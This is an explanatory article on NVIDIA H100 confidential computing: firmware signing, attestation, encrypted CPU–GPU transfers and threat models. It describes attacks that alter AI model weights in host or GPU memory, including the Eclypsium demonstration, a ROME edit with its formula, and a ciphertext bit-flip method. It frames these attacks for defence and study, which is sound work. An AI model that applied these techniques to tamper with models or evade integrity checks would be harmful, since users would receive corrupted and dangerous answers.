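# GPU firmware that outsiders cannot inspect, and what confidential computing protects on a compromised host

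## What runs beneath an AI workload, and what a compromised host can do to it

GPU confidential computing is a set of hardware and software protections that let a customer run an AI model on somebody else's server while hiding the model and its data from the people who run that server. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is the chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Many organisations rent GPUs from a cloud provider, which controls the building, the hardware and the software that starts it. NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, introduced the protections with its H100 GPU. They depend on firmware, the code that runs on a device's own small processors below the operating system. NVIDIA distributes most of its GPU firmware in compiled form, without the source code, so a customer who doesn't want to trust the provider's staff has to trust code that hardly anybody outside NVIDIA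 has read.

The *host* is the physical server and the software that runs it, including the operator's tools. A *compromised host* is one whose operator or privileged software may be hostile to the customer's workload. An intruder may have broken in, an administrator may be dishonest, or the operator may want to look at the customer's data. A customer working inside a rented machine would find it hard to tell these cases from one another or from normal service.

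### The layers of a GPU server

An AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The server loads the weights into the GPU's memory and uses them to process the user's text, called the prompt. This involves eight layers of software and hardware, from the customer's program down to the chip.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it on a rented server |
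|---|---|---|
| Application | Loads the weights, receives prompts, returns answers | The customer |
| Driver | Turns the application's requests into commands for the GPU | The customer installs it; NVIDIA writes it |
| Virtual machine | Gives the customer what looks like a whole computer, with its own operating system | The customer, within limits that the host sets |
| Hypervisor | Divides the physical server among virtual machines and assigns memory and devices to each | The cloud provider |
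| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | A separate small computer on the motherboard, for remote administration | The cloud provider; a specialist supplier often writes its firmware |
| CPU microcode | Defines how the main processor carries out some of its instructions | Intel or AMD writes it; the provider loads updates |
| GPU firmware | Starts the GPU, manages it and enforces its security modes | NVIDIA |
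| Silicon | The circuits themselves, and values fixed at the factory | The chip maker |

Code in a lower row can generally read or change code and data in the rows above it. An application can reach only the memory that the operating system grants it, and the operating system can reach only the memory that the hypervisor grants it. Neither can independently check the layer below it.

The table simplifies the order, since the BMC sits more beside the hypervisor than under it, and a server contains other privileged code that customers never see. Intel and AMD processors have a System Management Mode for low-level housekeeping. According to Microsoft, this mode has more privilege than the hypervisor and has traditionally had free access to memory and devices. In slides for a hardware security workshop, Minnich placed Intel's Management Engine lower still, describing it as a processor that can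 switch a machine on and rewrite its disks invisibly. "All the real action is moving to the service processors", he wrote. Modern GPUs have a similar arrangement. The H100, for example, has separate small processors for verifying its start-up code, managing the chip and running its security functions.

The CPU and the GPU exchange data over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard fast link between a processor and its add-in devices. A PCIe device usually moves data by direct memory access (DMA). The driver gives the device an address and a length, and the device then reads or writes main memory by itself while the CPU does other work. The CPU can also map GPU memory into its own address space and access it much like main memory.

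Without restrictions, a device with DMA could read everything in the server's memory. A unit called the IOMMU limits each device to the addresses listed for it in a table. Host software fills in this table, so the IOMMU protects the host from a bad device but does little to protect a customer from the host. The IOMMU may also be off. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), that is the default in BIOS settings (the server's start-up configuration).

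### What a signature on firmware shows

Makers have to fix bugs after they have sold a chip, so much of the code at the bottom of the table can change. Intel and AMD, for example, ship microcode as a file that the server loads into the CPU at start-up, and a new file changes how the processor behaves. Anyone who could load their own file at this level would control everything above it, so makers use digital signatures to stop that.

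The maker computes a hash of the firmware file, a short number that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, and signs the hash with a secret private key. The chip holds the matching public key, or a hash of that key. Before it runs a new file, the chip recomputes the file's hash and checks the signature. A file that passes was signed by someone who holds the private key and has not been altered since.

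The signature check does not show what the code does. Firmware can have a valid signature and still contain a serious bug or a back door added by its maker. An old release with a known vulnerability also passes, unless the chip tracks versions and rejects older ones.

Chips keep that count, and other facts that must not change, in fuses, which are microscopic elements that the factory, or later the firmware, can burn once and nobody can restore. Fuses typically hold the hash of the maker's public key, a secret unique to the chip, the oldest firmware version the chip will accept, and a flag that closes the debugging ports used during development. Together with a small program in read-only memory that runs before anything else, they form the root of trust, on which every later check depends. CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, publishes an open specification for such a component, called Caliptra.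 It covers signature checks and the chip's lifecycle, and one of its aims is to let the machine's owner authorise the chip's moves from one lifecycle state to the next.

*Secure boot* applies the signature check in a chain. The program in read-only memory verifies the next program before handing over control, that program verifies the one after it, and the machine stops if any check fails. Microsoft says Windows 10 starts this way to keep malicious firmware from taking control before the operating system's loader runs.

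*Measured boot* records what loads but does not block it. Each stage hashes the next one and adds the result to a register in a protected chip, commonly a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software cannot set this register to a value of its choice because the only way to change it is to extend it, which replaces the old value *r* with H(*r* ‖ *m*), the hash of *r* joined to the new measurement *m*. The final value depends on every measurement and their order, so a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the trace of its own loading.

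In the basic form of attestation, the TPM signs its record and sends it to somebody outside the machine. The recipient trusts the signature because a certificate authority vouches for the TPM's key, as *Securing the Boot Process* (2019) explains. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says its networking hardware also supports attestation, including the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. A confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts to keep the host from reading it, receives its secrets only after the CPU and GPU have passed attestation. NVIDIA says this exchange typically happens once, at start-up.

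The timing matters. Secure boot and measured boot both concern what a machine loads, and a model may then sit in memory for weeks.

### What a hostile host can do to an unprotected workload

The easiest attack from a compromised host is reading a virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor assigns each virtual machine its memory, so it can map the same memory for itself and copy the contents. Model weights commonly pass through main memory on their way from disk to GPU, and prompts and answers pass through it with every request. Encrypting the disk or the network connection does not prevent this, because the application has to decrypt the data before using it. Someone in control of the hypervisor can therefore copy an entire model, and the copying would not appear in the customer's logs.

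The same access also lets an attacker change the model's weights. Random changes would probably turn the model's answers to gibberish and reveal the attack, but an attacker can also make precise edits. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) report such an edit in *Hands Off*, made in their laboratory at Stealthium, which sells GPU security monitoring. They used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published technique for changing a single association in a model.

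ROME treats one weight matrix *W* as a kind of lookup. An internal pattern *k*, which stands for a subject such as a particular city, goes in, and the vector *Wk*, which encodes what the model associates with that subject, comes out. To make the model produce a false association *v* for that subject, the attacker replaces *W* with

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*)

and picks the vector *u* so that other patterns shift as little as possible. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*. Most other answers stay close to what they were, so a general test of the model's quality could easily miss the change. Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that security tools built around the CPU miss this class of attack too, since the rewriting takes place on the GPU.

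The experiment's malicious module ran inside the customer's own software, so this was not an attack by the host. A confidential VM would not have stopped it, because a confidential VM keeps out the host, not malicious software the customer installs. The experiment is useful here mainly because it shows how small an edit an attacker needs once they can write to a model's memory.

A hostile host can falsify results without knowing how to alter a model's weights. It can change the system prompt (the instructions a service places before each user's question) or replace an answer on its way out. An operator who charges for a large model could also run a smaller, cheaper one and return its output under the larger one's name. In each case, the customer still receives fluent text.

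### NVIDIA's study of BMC firmware

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is an attractive way in for an outsider who wants control of a server. It works independently of the server's operating system, and parts of it work even when the server is off. Through it an administrator can change start-up settings, install firmware and use the machine as if sitting at its keyboard and screen. NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers rely on one.

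NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's Offensive Security Research team attacked a BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI) that many data centres use. The team had no source code, so it reverse-engineered the firmware from a device image. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

Some of the flaws were elementary. At login, the BMC compared the user name with the real one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. The response time therefore revealed how many leading characters were right, so the team could work out valid names. With a valid name, they could exploit a weakness known since 2013, in which the login protocol reveals a hash of the password, and then guess the password offline. The firmware also stored its encrypted passwords next to the keys for decrypting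 them. The team read the complete user database through a programming interface.

One flaw could be exploited without logging in. The firmware copied part of a login attempt into a fixed-size space in memory without checking its length, so the team could use an overlong entry to take over the program and run their own code. Most current software has defences that make such a bug hard to exploit, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses, but this firmware had none of the usual ones.

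The team then moved from the BMC to the host. Using the remote keyboard and screen, they changed the host's boot loader settings and got a command line on its operating system without any of its passwords. Secure boot was off on that machine, which made this easier, but turning it on would not have been enough, because another interface let the BMC write to the flash chip that holds the host's start-up settings. The team confirmed by testing that they could disable secure boot that way.

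NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI so that AMI could patch them and coordinate fixes among its customers, and it issued its own vulnerability notices to speed up the process. In many cases an attacker would also need network access to the BMC, which NVIDIA advises operators to keep on an isolated network. Eclypsium (2024), a security company, had already pointed to a flaw in the BMC of NVIDIA's earlier DGX A100 server that was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity and let an attacker run code without logging in. NVIDIA patched it in January 2024. Patches help only where operators install them, and the tenant of a virtual machine ordinarily cannot find out which BMC firmware the underlying server is running.

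### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published the results of a demonstration in which such a compromise affected a model's answers. NVIDIA was a partner in the work, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). CNN had the research first, and Lyngaas (2026) reported it the same day in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

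The attack exploits the timing weakness described above. Even if an operator carefully verifies a model's files before loading them, a component with enough privilege can alter the weights and system prompts once they are in host or GPU memory. The earlier verification will still show as passed. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026).

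Eclypsium ran the attack on an NVIDIA computing platform. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reported that the attacker needed to control either the BMC or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card of the same type as the BlueField-3. Certain security settings also had to be off. An attacker who controlled the DPU could then read and change code and data in the server's memory, presumably by DMA, which is how such a card normally exchanges data with its host.

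After the researchers altered its weights remotely, a model gave a considerably higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another case, the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. According to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the attack could take less than a minute and users would notice nothing.

Eclypsium's report also considers subtler effects. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, gives the example of a model that writes software. A slight change at runtime could make the model more likely to use weak certificate checks or an unsafe library. Geller describes the host, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. If so, an attacker might not need the BMC or the DPU.

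NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Eclypsium said that the value of the protections depends on how operators configure and use them. These statements are compatible, because the demonstration depended on the relevant settings being off and NVIDIA's reply holds only if they are on. The practical risk depends on how many data centres leave the settings off, and an attack on one platform doesn't show how common that is.

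Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and judged them credible. Eclypsium sells firmware monitoring, however. It added NVIDIA hardware, including the H100, to its product in 2024, and now markets checks of GPUs, servers and BMCs to the operators of AI data centres. Eclypsium (2025) announced that it joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025. NVIDIA also had a new security platform to promote when the results came out. The central result is still hard to doubt, because anyone who can write to a model's memory can change its answers. The commercial interest is a better reason for caution about how common such attacks are likely to be, or how hard they are to detect without a product like Eclypsium's.

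### Four adversaries

A defence against one kind of attacker may be worthless against another, so it matters which attacker is assumed. There are four kinds to consider.

*Another customer* starts with the least access. This person rents part of the same server, or previously rented it, and has no authority over the host but may gain it. In 2026 two research teams independently caused memory faults on NVIDIA GPUs and used them to take control of the whole machine, as Schneier on Security reported. A previous customer may also leave an implant behind. In the Cloudborne attack, which Eclypsium disclosed in 2019, weaknesses in server-management firmware allowed an implant in the BMC to survive from one customer to the next.

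*An intruder or administrator with control of the host's software* can use the hypervisor, the host's drivers and perhaps the BMC or DPU, but does not touch the hardware. The BMC study and the Eclypsium demonstration concern this adversary. Confidential VMs exist largely to defend against it. Their designers treat the hypervisor, the system administrators and the attached devices as untrusted, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

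*An operator with physical access* can open the case, place an interposer (a small circuit) between a memory module and its slot, and interfere with the traffic. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that combined an interposer with control of the server to replay stale encrypted data. The attacker does not have to break the encryption, because the processor receives an old value in place of the current one, decrypts it and continues. DDRop worked against Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the technologies that confidential VMs rely on.

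*The chip maker, or whoever can compel it,* needs no access to the server. The maker holds the private keys, so it can sign harmful firmware that passes secure boot. It also publishes the reference values that customers check an attestation report against, so the report can look clean too. A government with legal power over the company could demand such firmware, and a thief with the signing key could also get it past secure boot. China has accused NVIDIA of building back doors into its chips. A comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* quotes Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, who was sceptical of the claim. A valid signature and a clean attestation report can't settle such a dispute, because the accused company is the source of both. Someone other than the maker would have to examine the firmware and the chip.

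## How NVIDIA's H100 protects a workload from its host

NVIDIA's defence against a hostile host relies on both the CPU and the GPU. The CPU blocks the hypervisor from accessing a virtual machine's memory, while the GPU blocks the host from accessing GPU memory and encrypts data it exchanges with that virtual machine. NVIDIA made the GPU protections available to early H100 users in July 2023, and NVIDIA (2024) announced their general release the following February. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell and Rubin generations all support them.

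### Confidential virtual machines

The CPU creates a temporary key for each confidential VM. An encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller uses that key to encrypt everything the VM writes to its private memory and decrypt it when the VM reads it back, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets only ciphertext. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the essential condition is that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold the keys.

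Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from overwriting that memory, so the CPU also controls which software may access each page. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) therefore recommends AMD processors with SEV-SNP over those with only the older SEV, which lacks the protection against tampering. Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP is TDX.

The host still starts the VM, decides when it runs, and sets how much memory it gets. The CPU hashes the software loaded at launch and signs the hash with a key that traces back to Intel or AMD. A customer can check this signed hash to verify what the host started before sending the VM anything secret, such as the key that decrypts a model.

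Intel's older SGX technology protects only a single process. In *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) explain why NVIDIA built on technology that protects whole virtual machines (VMs) instead. An SGX application needs rewriting or special middleware, and its protected code cannot call the operating system or its drivers. In a confidential VM, the application runs unchanged and the NVIDIA driver runs beside it. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, the hardware and code that must behave correctly for the protection to hold, because it now includes a complete guest operating system.

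### Why encrypted input and output is not enough for a GPU

A confidential VM still has to use disks and network cards. These devices cannot read its private memory, so the VM shares some unprotected pages with them as a staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. The VM encrypts the data in private memory and copies the ciphertext into the buffer, and the device reads it from there by DMA. For network traffic, the VM typically uses TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. For disks, it uses a disk-encryption system such as LUKS, and the disk can store the ciphertext without ever having the key.

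A GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, so it needs the decryption key. Once it has decrypted the data, the host could read it from the GPU's memory. The customer therefore needs a way to verify that the GPU is genuine, the GPU and the VM need keys that the host doesn't have, and the GPU has to block the host from accessing its memory.

Academic researchers proposed ways to protect GPU workloads from the host before NVIDIA sold a product that did so. Graviton (2018) changed the GPU's command processor, but its designers could evaluate it only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware was closed to them. HIX (2019) changed the connection between CPU and GPU and had no defence against physical attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the practical route was for the maker to change its own hardware and firmware. This also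 left the maker best able to inspect the result.

### The engines inside the GPU

Several small processors and data-moving circuits on the H100 handle its security. NVIDIA's public documents show most of them only as boxes in diagrams. In the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, NVIDIA staff said that two of the components' names are internal and that the company does not document them further. Much of the detail below comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who intercepted traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and compared it with the company's patents and talks.

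| Engine | Work in confidential mode | Session keys |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts from read-only memory and checks the next firmware before it runs | None |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Initialises and manages the GPU; agrees a shared secret with the driver | 6 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, decrypts data sent to it, erases freed memory | 6 |
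| Copy engines | Move data in and out of protected GPU memory, encrypting and decrypting it | 32 |

It is unclear which engine sets up confidential mode and produces the attestation report. NVIDIA's 2023 talk assigned both jobs to the FSP, while its patents assign them to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think the work may have moved between engines as the design developed. They argue that the difference doesn't affect security, because a customer has to trust both engines.

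### Start-up, from reset to session keys

The host itself turns on confidential mode by writing a setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU, either over PCIe or through the BMC, and then resetting the GPU. The setting takes effect only at a reset, during which the GPU blocks access to its memory until its firmware has erased everything there. If the host switches confidential mode off during a job, the job's data in GPU memory is therefore erased before the host can read it.

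After the erasure, the firmware sets up a firewall before enabling PCIe. Normally, the host can reach the GPU's control registers and memory through windows in the CPU's address space called base address registers. In confidential mode, the firewall closes the window onto protected GPU memory and hides most of the control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero and 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA keeps a few registers open for managing the GPU, but has not published a list that would let outsiders judge whether each one is harmless.

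According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the H100 also limits the BMC to anonymous information about the card's health and turns off the JTAG debugging port. It disables its performance counters too, because an observer could use them to infer what a program is doing.

Alongside these steps, a separate Microchip security chip, on boards that have one, checks the signature on the FSP's firmware, and the FSP's own read-only program checks it again. The FSP then waits for the NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the confidential VM and supplies the next two pieces of firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this arrangement as much simpler than the previous generation's, in which the driver had to guide several engines through several stages.

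The driver places both pieces of the firmware in unprotected system memory and sends the FSP the address of the first, along with its hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies that piece and checks its signature. Without the copy, the host could replace the firmware after the check, because it can write to that memory. Once running, the first piece copies the second, larger one into GPU memory, checks it and starts it on the GSP.

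The driver and the GSP now need a shared secret, but every message between them passes through the host. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for setting up secure sessions with devices, which includes a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In the textbook version, both sides start with a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The driver picks a secret *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*, and the GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, which gives both of them *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*. The host can read the two numbers sent, but nobody knows a practical way to compute *gᵃᵇ* mod *p* from them when the numbers are large enough.

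A Diffie–Hellman exchange doesn't show who is at the other end. The host could answer in the GPU's place and agree on one secret with the driver and another with the GPU. Attestation gives the driver the GPU's certified identity, which it needs to rule this out.

From the shared master secret, the two sides derive 44 session keys, which Gu and colleagues list in full. The GSP has two keys for commands and replies, two for memory transfers, and two for reports of memory faults. SEC2 has a data key and a signing key for each of three users: applications, the operating-system driver and the channel that erases memory. Each of the H100's eight logical copy engines has four keys, one for application traffic and one for driver traffic in each direction, for a total of 32.

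Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. They also prevent the two sides from encrypting different data under the same key and message number, which could happen if both directions shared a key, because each side numbers its own messages.

### A block of weights on its way to the GPU

Suppose a customer is loading a model, and one block of its weights has to travel from the confidential VM to the GPU. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe the route:

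1. The weights sit in the VM's private memory, where the application can use them and the hypervisor cannot.
2. The driver encrypts the block with a copy engine's key for data going to the GPU. It also computes an authentication tag, a short value that depends on the key and on every bit of the ciphertext.
3. The driver puts the ciphertext and tag in the staging buffer, which the host can read and write.
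4. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe by DMA, recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key, and compares the two.
5. If the tags match, the copy engine writes the decrypted weights into protected GPU memory, where the GPU's compute engines can use them.

Results return by the same path in reverse, encrypted with a different key. Gu and colleagues confirmed part of this by watching the application-level driver fetch the copy engines' keys and call standard encryption functions. That driver is closed source, so they had to infer the rest of its behaviour.

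The encryption method is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It generates a stream of random-looking bits from the key *K* and a message number called the initialization vector (IV), and combines the stream with the plaintext *P* using exclusive-or, written ⊕:

*C* = *P* ⊕ *S*(*K*, IV)

The receiver generates the same stream and applies ⊕ again to recover *P*. The host can read *C* but cannot compute *S* without *K*, so reading the staging buffer or attaching a recorder to the PCIe link reveals nothing about the block's contents. The IV changes with every message, so identical blocks produce unrelated ciphertexts.

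Encryption alone would do little to prevent alteration. If the host flips one bit of the ciphertext *C*, the same bit of the plaintext *P* flips after decryption. Many customers run models whose weights are public, so the host may already know *P*. It could then replace *C* with *C* ⊕ *P* ⊕ *P*′, which the GPU would decrypt to *P*′, a block the host chose. The host could plant an edit like the ROME one this way without learning the key. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that tampering with encrypted traffic is very unlikely to have a predictable effect, and they warn mainly about silent errors. This understates the danger when the attacker already has the weights.

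The tag stops this attack because the host cannot compute a valid tag for the altered ciphertext without the key. The copy engine's comparison therefore fails, and decryption ends in an error.

The host might instead save a genuine block with its valid tag and send it again later, to make the GPU reload old data. The message number prevents this, because each side keeps its own count and the receiver ignores any number the sender supplies. If the original block was message 7, the copy engine moves its counter to 8 after accepting it. When the old ciphertext arrives again, the engine computes the tag for message 8, which does not match the old tag. The check also fails if the host swaps two blocks or drops one.

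An attacker could also target the commands instead of the data, for instance by ordering a copy engine to write the weights out of protected GPU memory. The hardware limits what this could achieve, because copy engines must encrypt any data they move out of that memory, and compute engines cannot write outside it. The commands still need protection, so their queues belong in protected GPU memory, but the firewall prevents the CPU from writing there.

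Access to protected GPU memory starts with SEC2. Gu and colleagues traced how this works for the driver that moves memory pages between CPU and GPU. The driver signs a fixed set of commands, and SEC2 verifies the signatures before executing the commands, which create 16 pairs of queues inside protected GPU memory. From then on, each working queue alternates between decrypting the next command into protected memory and running it. Gu and colleagues also found that the host can still see some of the bookkeeping around these transfers.

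AES-GCM must never encrypt two messages with the same key and IV. The messages would share a keystream, and XORing their ciphertexts would cancel it out, leaving the XOR of the two plaintexts. If all 96 bits of the IV counted messages, a GPU sending a billion messages a second would take more than two trillion years to repeat an IV. However, NVIDIA's release notes list running out of IVs as a known problem that crashes the application, so presumably only part of the IV is a message counter.

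Using one key for a long time also helps an eavesdropper who records the traffic and tries to decrypt it. At the general release in 2024, a customer who wanted new keys had to shut down the confidential VM and start another. By August 2025, NVIDIA's software could replace keys on a single H100 during a job, but NVIDIA (2025) listed this feature as missing for Blackwell and for the H100's multi-GPU mode. A newer alternative, for Blackwell GPUs with suitable CPUs, encrypts the PCIe link itself and eliminates the staging buffer.

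### Attestation, step by step

The host chose the GPU, set its mode and relayed every message of the key exchange. Before sending any weights, the customer needs evidence that the device at the other end of that exchange is a real H100 in confidential mode with approved firmware.

NVIDIA burns a private key into the fuses of each H100 at the factory. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. Customers have to trust that NVIDIA destroys those copies.

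The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, rather than with this fused key. At each full reset, it derives the attestation key by combining its fused secret with measurements of the firmware it has loaded, so a change to the measured firmware also changes the attestation key. It then uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

A program called a verifier, which can run inside the confidential VM, starts the check by generating a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU has to include this number in its signed report. Otherwise the host could record a good report, change something, and present the old report as new.

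The verifier next establishes whose key signed the report. It works through a chain of five certificates:

- The attestation certificate contains the public key for checking the report.
- The device identity certificate identifies this particular GPU.
- The provisioner certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signed the GPU's identity.
- The model certificate comes between the provisioner and the root.
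- The root certificate is NVIDIA's own and signs itself.

The GPU supplies the first two and the driver supplies the others. The verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise forge a complete chain, including the root. It also checks an online NVIDIA service for revoked certificates in the chain, since NVIDIA would revoke a certificate if its private key leaked. Nertney notes that an offline verifier can check signatures but may be using an outdated revocation list.

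If the certificates are valid, the verifier checks the report's signature and reads its contents. The report has 64 measurement records, each containing a hash of some component or configuration, and a separate block that gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the measurements include the fuse settings that control debugging, the firmware from the card and from the driver package, and the state of the PCIe firewall after start-up. Some values stay fixed for the session, while others can change after start-up, and the customer can request a new report at any time. This partly solves the timing problem of checks made only at boot, but only for customers who request another report.

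The verifier compares these records with reference measurements, which are NVIDIA's published hashes for approved firmware. NVIDIA signs one file of hashes for each driver release and another for each VBIOS release. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* describes the public server that holds these files. The verifier picks the two files that match the versions in the report, checks their signatures and compares the values one by one. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

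As with signatures, an old release with a known flaw still passes, because it matches its own reference file. To block such a release, either NVIDIA has to revoke the file's certificate or the customer has to set a minimum version. Even without these measures, the H100's firmware package cannot be downgraded from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier, according to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*.

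Customers can run the verifier themselves or send the evidence to NVIDIA's remote service, which compares it with reference measurements and returns a signed result. The local verifier is open to inspection, but it still relies on NVIDIA for the reference measurements and revocation information.

In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer described loading a modified NVIDIA driver into the operating system and finding that attestation still passed. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver program itself, which runs on the CPU.

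That program negotiates the master secret behind all 44 session keys, so a malicious version could expose everything those keys protect. The customer has to check the program through the confidential VM's launch measurement, or through further checks that start from that measurement. Intel therefore describes two independent verifiers, one for the CPU side and one for the GPU. A clean GPU report provides little assurance if the CPU's report is missing or forged.

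In full confidential mode, the last step is for the customer, or software acting for them, to set the GPU to "ready". The driver accepts no work until then, and NVIDIA states that a successful attestation does not set this state automatically. The command does not require a successful attestation either, so a careless customer could skip the check and set the GPU to ready anyway.

Developer mode makes it riskier for a customer not to check the attestation result. It follows the same workflow as full confidential mode but allows performance profiling, and NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about how many of the other protections remain on. A host could boot the GPU in this mode, and the customer's programs would run normally because the GPU is ready from the start. Attestation would fail, though, so a customer who checked the result would notice.

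### What the design assumes about the attacker

The stated threat model gives the host a great deal of power. As Gu and colleagues set it out, the attacker may:

- control the boot firmware, System Management Mode, the hypervisor, the host's operating system and attached devices, and read the host's memory;
- watch and alter the traffic between CPU and GPU;
- change the GPU's settings through administration tools or the BMC, and install different firmware on it;
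- move the GPU from one confidential VM to another, detach and reattach it, or pull it out of the server.

NVIDIA's list of covered threats also includes attempts to roll software or data back to older versions, attacks on the encryption, and "basic physical attacks". These physical attacks use devices such as interposers to record traffic on the PCIe link or the CPU's memory bus. The GPU can defend only the PCIe link. Intel or AMD provides the protection for the CPU's memory, and DDRop defeated both companies' versions with an interposer.

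The threat model excludes denial of service. The host can cut the power, disconnect the network or never run the VM, and encryption can't prevent that. The keys and data are protected even then, because the GPU destroys its session keys when it resets. Customers have to rely on their contract with the provider for availability.

The threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring. This matters because the weights, prompts and intermediate results are unencrypted in the H100's memory, where the firewall keeps the host from reading them. NVIDIA reasons that an ordinary interposer can't reach this memory, because it is in the same package as the GPU, and that leaving it unencrypted lets the GPU compute and read memory at full speed. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with its memory outside the GPU package, does encrypt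 traffic between the GPU and its memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Gu and colleagues consider an attack on the H100's package difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That should deter most operators, but a well-funded attacker could afford to lose several chips.

The design treats all software inside the confidential VM as trusted, so an intruder who gets in through a flaw in the customer's application can use the GPU with the customer's own keys.

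On the GPU side, the trusted computing base includes the chip and all the firmware its security processors run. This firmware sets up the firewall, takes part in the key exchange, handles decrypted data and produces the evidence customers use to judge it. A serious flaw in an approved release could expose a model even if every signature and measurement were correct.

Customers would therefore have good reason to want outsiders to look for such flaws. But since its T4 GPU, which came two generations before the H100, NVIDIA has encrypted its firmware as well as signing it. Nertney says the encryption is meant to keep attackers from easily reviewing the firmware for vulnerabilities. It also makes that review harder for independent researchers.

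## What outside researchers could and could not learn about the H100

Gu and colleagues studied the H100's confidential mode in detail without the firmware's source code. They posted a first version of their paper, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, in July 2025 and presented a revised version in 2026 at MLSys, a machine-learning systems conference. The study is a good test of how much outsiders can establish about closed firmware by observing its inputs and outputs.

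### Why closed firmware resists review

The group describes three obstacles. NVIDIA publishes few detailed specifications, so the group had no official description to compare the H100's behaviour with. Most of the components are closed, including the CUDA user-mode driver (the NVIDIA library that turns an application's requests into work for the GPU) and the firmware on the GPU's security processors. The system is also very complicated. In confidential mode, moving memory pages between CPU and GPU can involve two copy engines with different keys, plus a queue used only to advance another queue to its next command.

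Researchers can make up for missing documents by experimenting, but an experiment only shows what one chip did with one version of its software. *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) showed how misleading such results can be. It examined PixelVault, an academic proposal for keeping encryption keys in an NVIDIA GPU's registers, the small storage cells inside its processors. The design was meant to keep the keys secret even if an attacker controlled the rest of the machine. It relied on several properties of the GPU, some of which NVIDIA had confirmed and others that the designers had partly tested or assumed.

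Zhu's team changed a running program after the GPU had loaded all of its code into the instruction cache, a small fast memory next to the processors. This had been assumed to be impossible. The team started a program that added matrices, found its code in GPU memory after a 3.1-second search, and overwrote the additions with subtractions. The overwrite had no effect when the program's main loop was smaller than 32 KB, because the GPU kept using the cached copy. The team then emptied the cache through control registers that NVIDIA had not documented, and the program began to subtract.

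PixelVault's security also depended on register contents being unrecoverable after a program ended. Its designers had tested this and recovered nothing. Zhu's team recovered the values with a modified debugger, which worked as long as the same process had another program running on the GPU. The designers had also assumed that nobody could attach a debugger to a program built without debugging support, but newer versions of NVIDIA's software allowed it.

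Zhu and colleagues blame the shifting boundary between hardware and software. A protection built into the circuits of one GPU, where nobody can bypass it, may be implemented in another version as software that an attacker can bypass. Ordinary programs would run the same on both, so a test of the first is poor evidence about the second.

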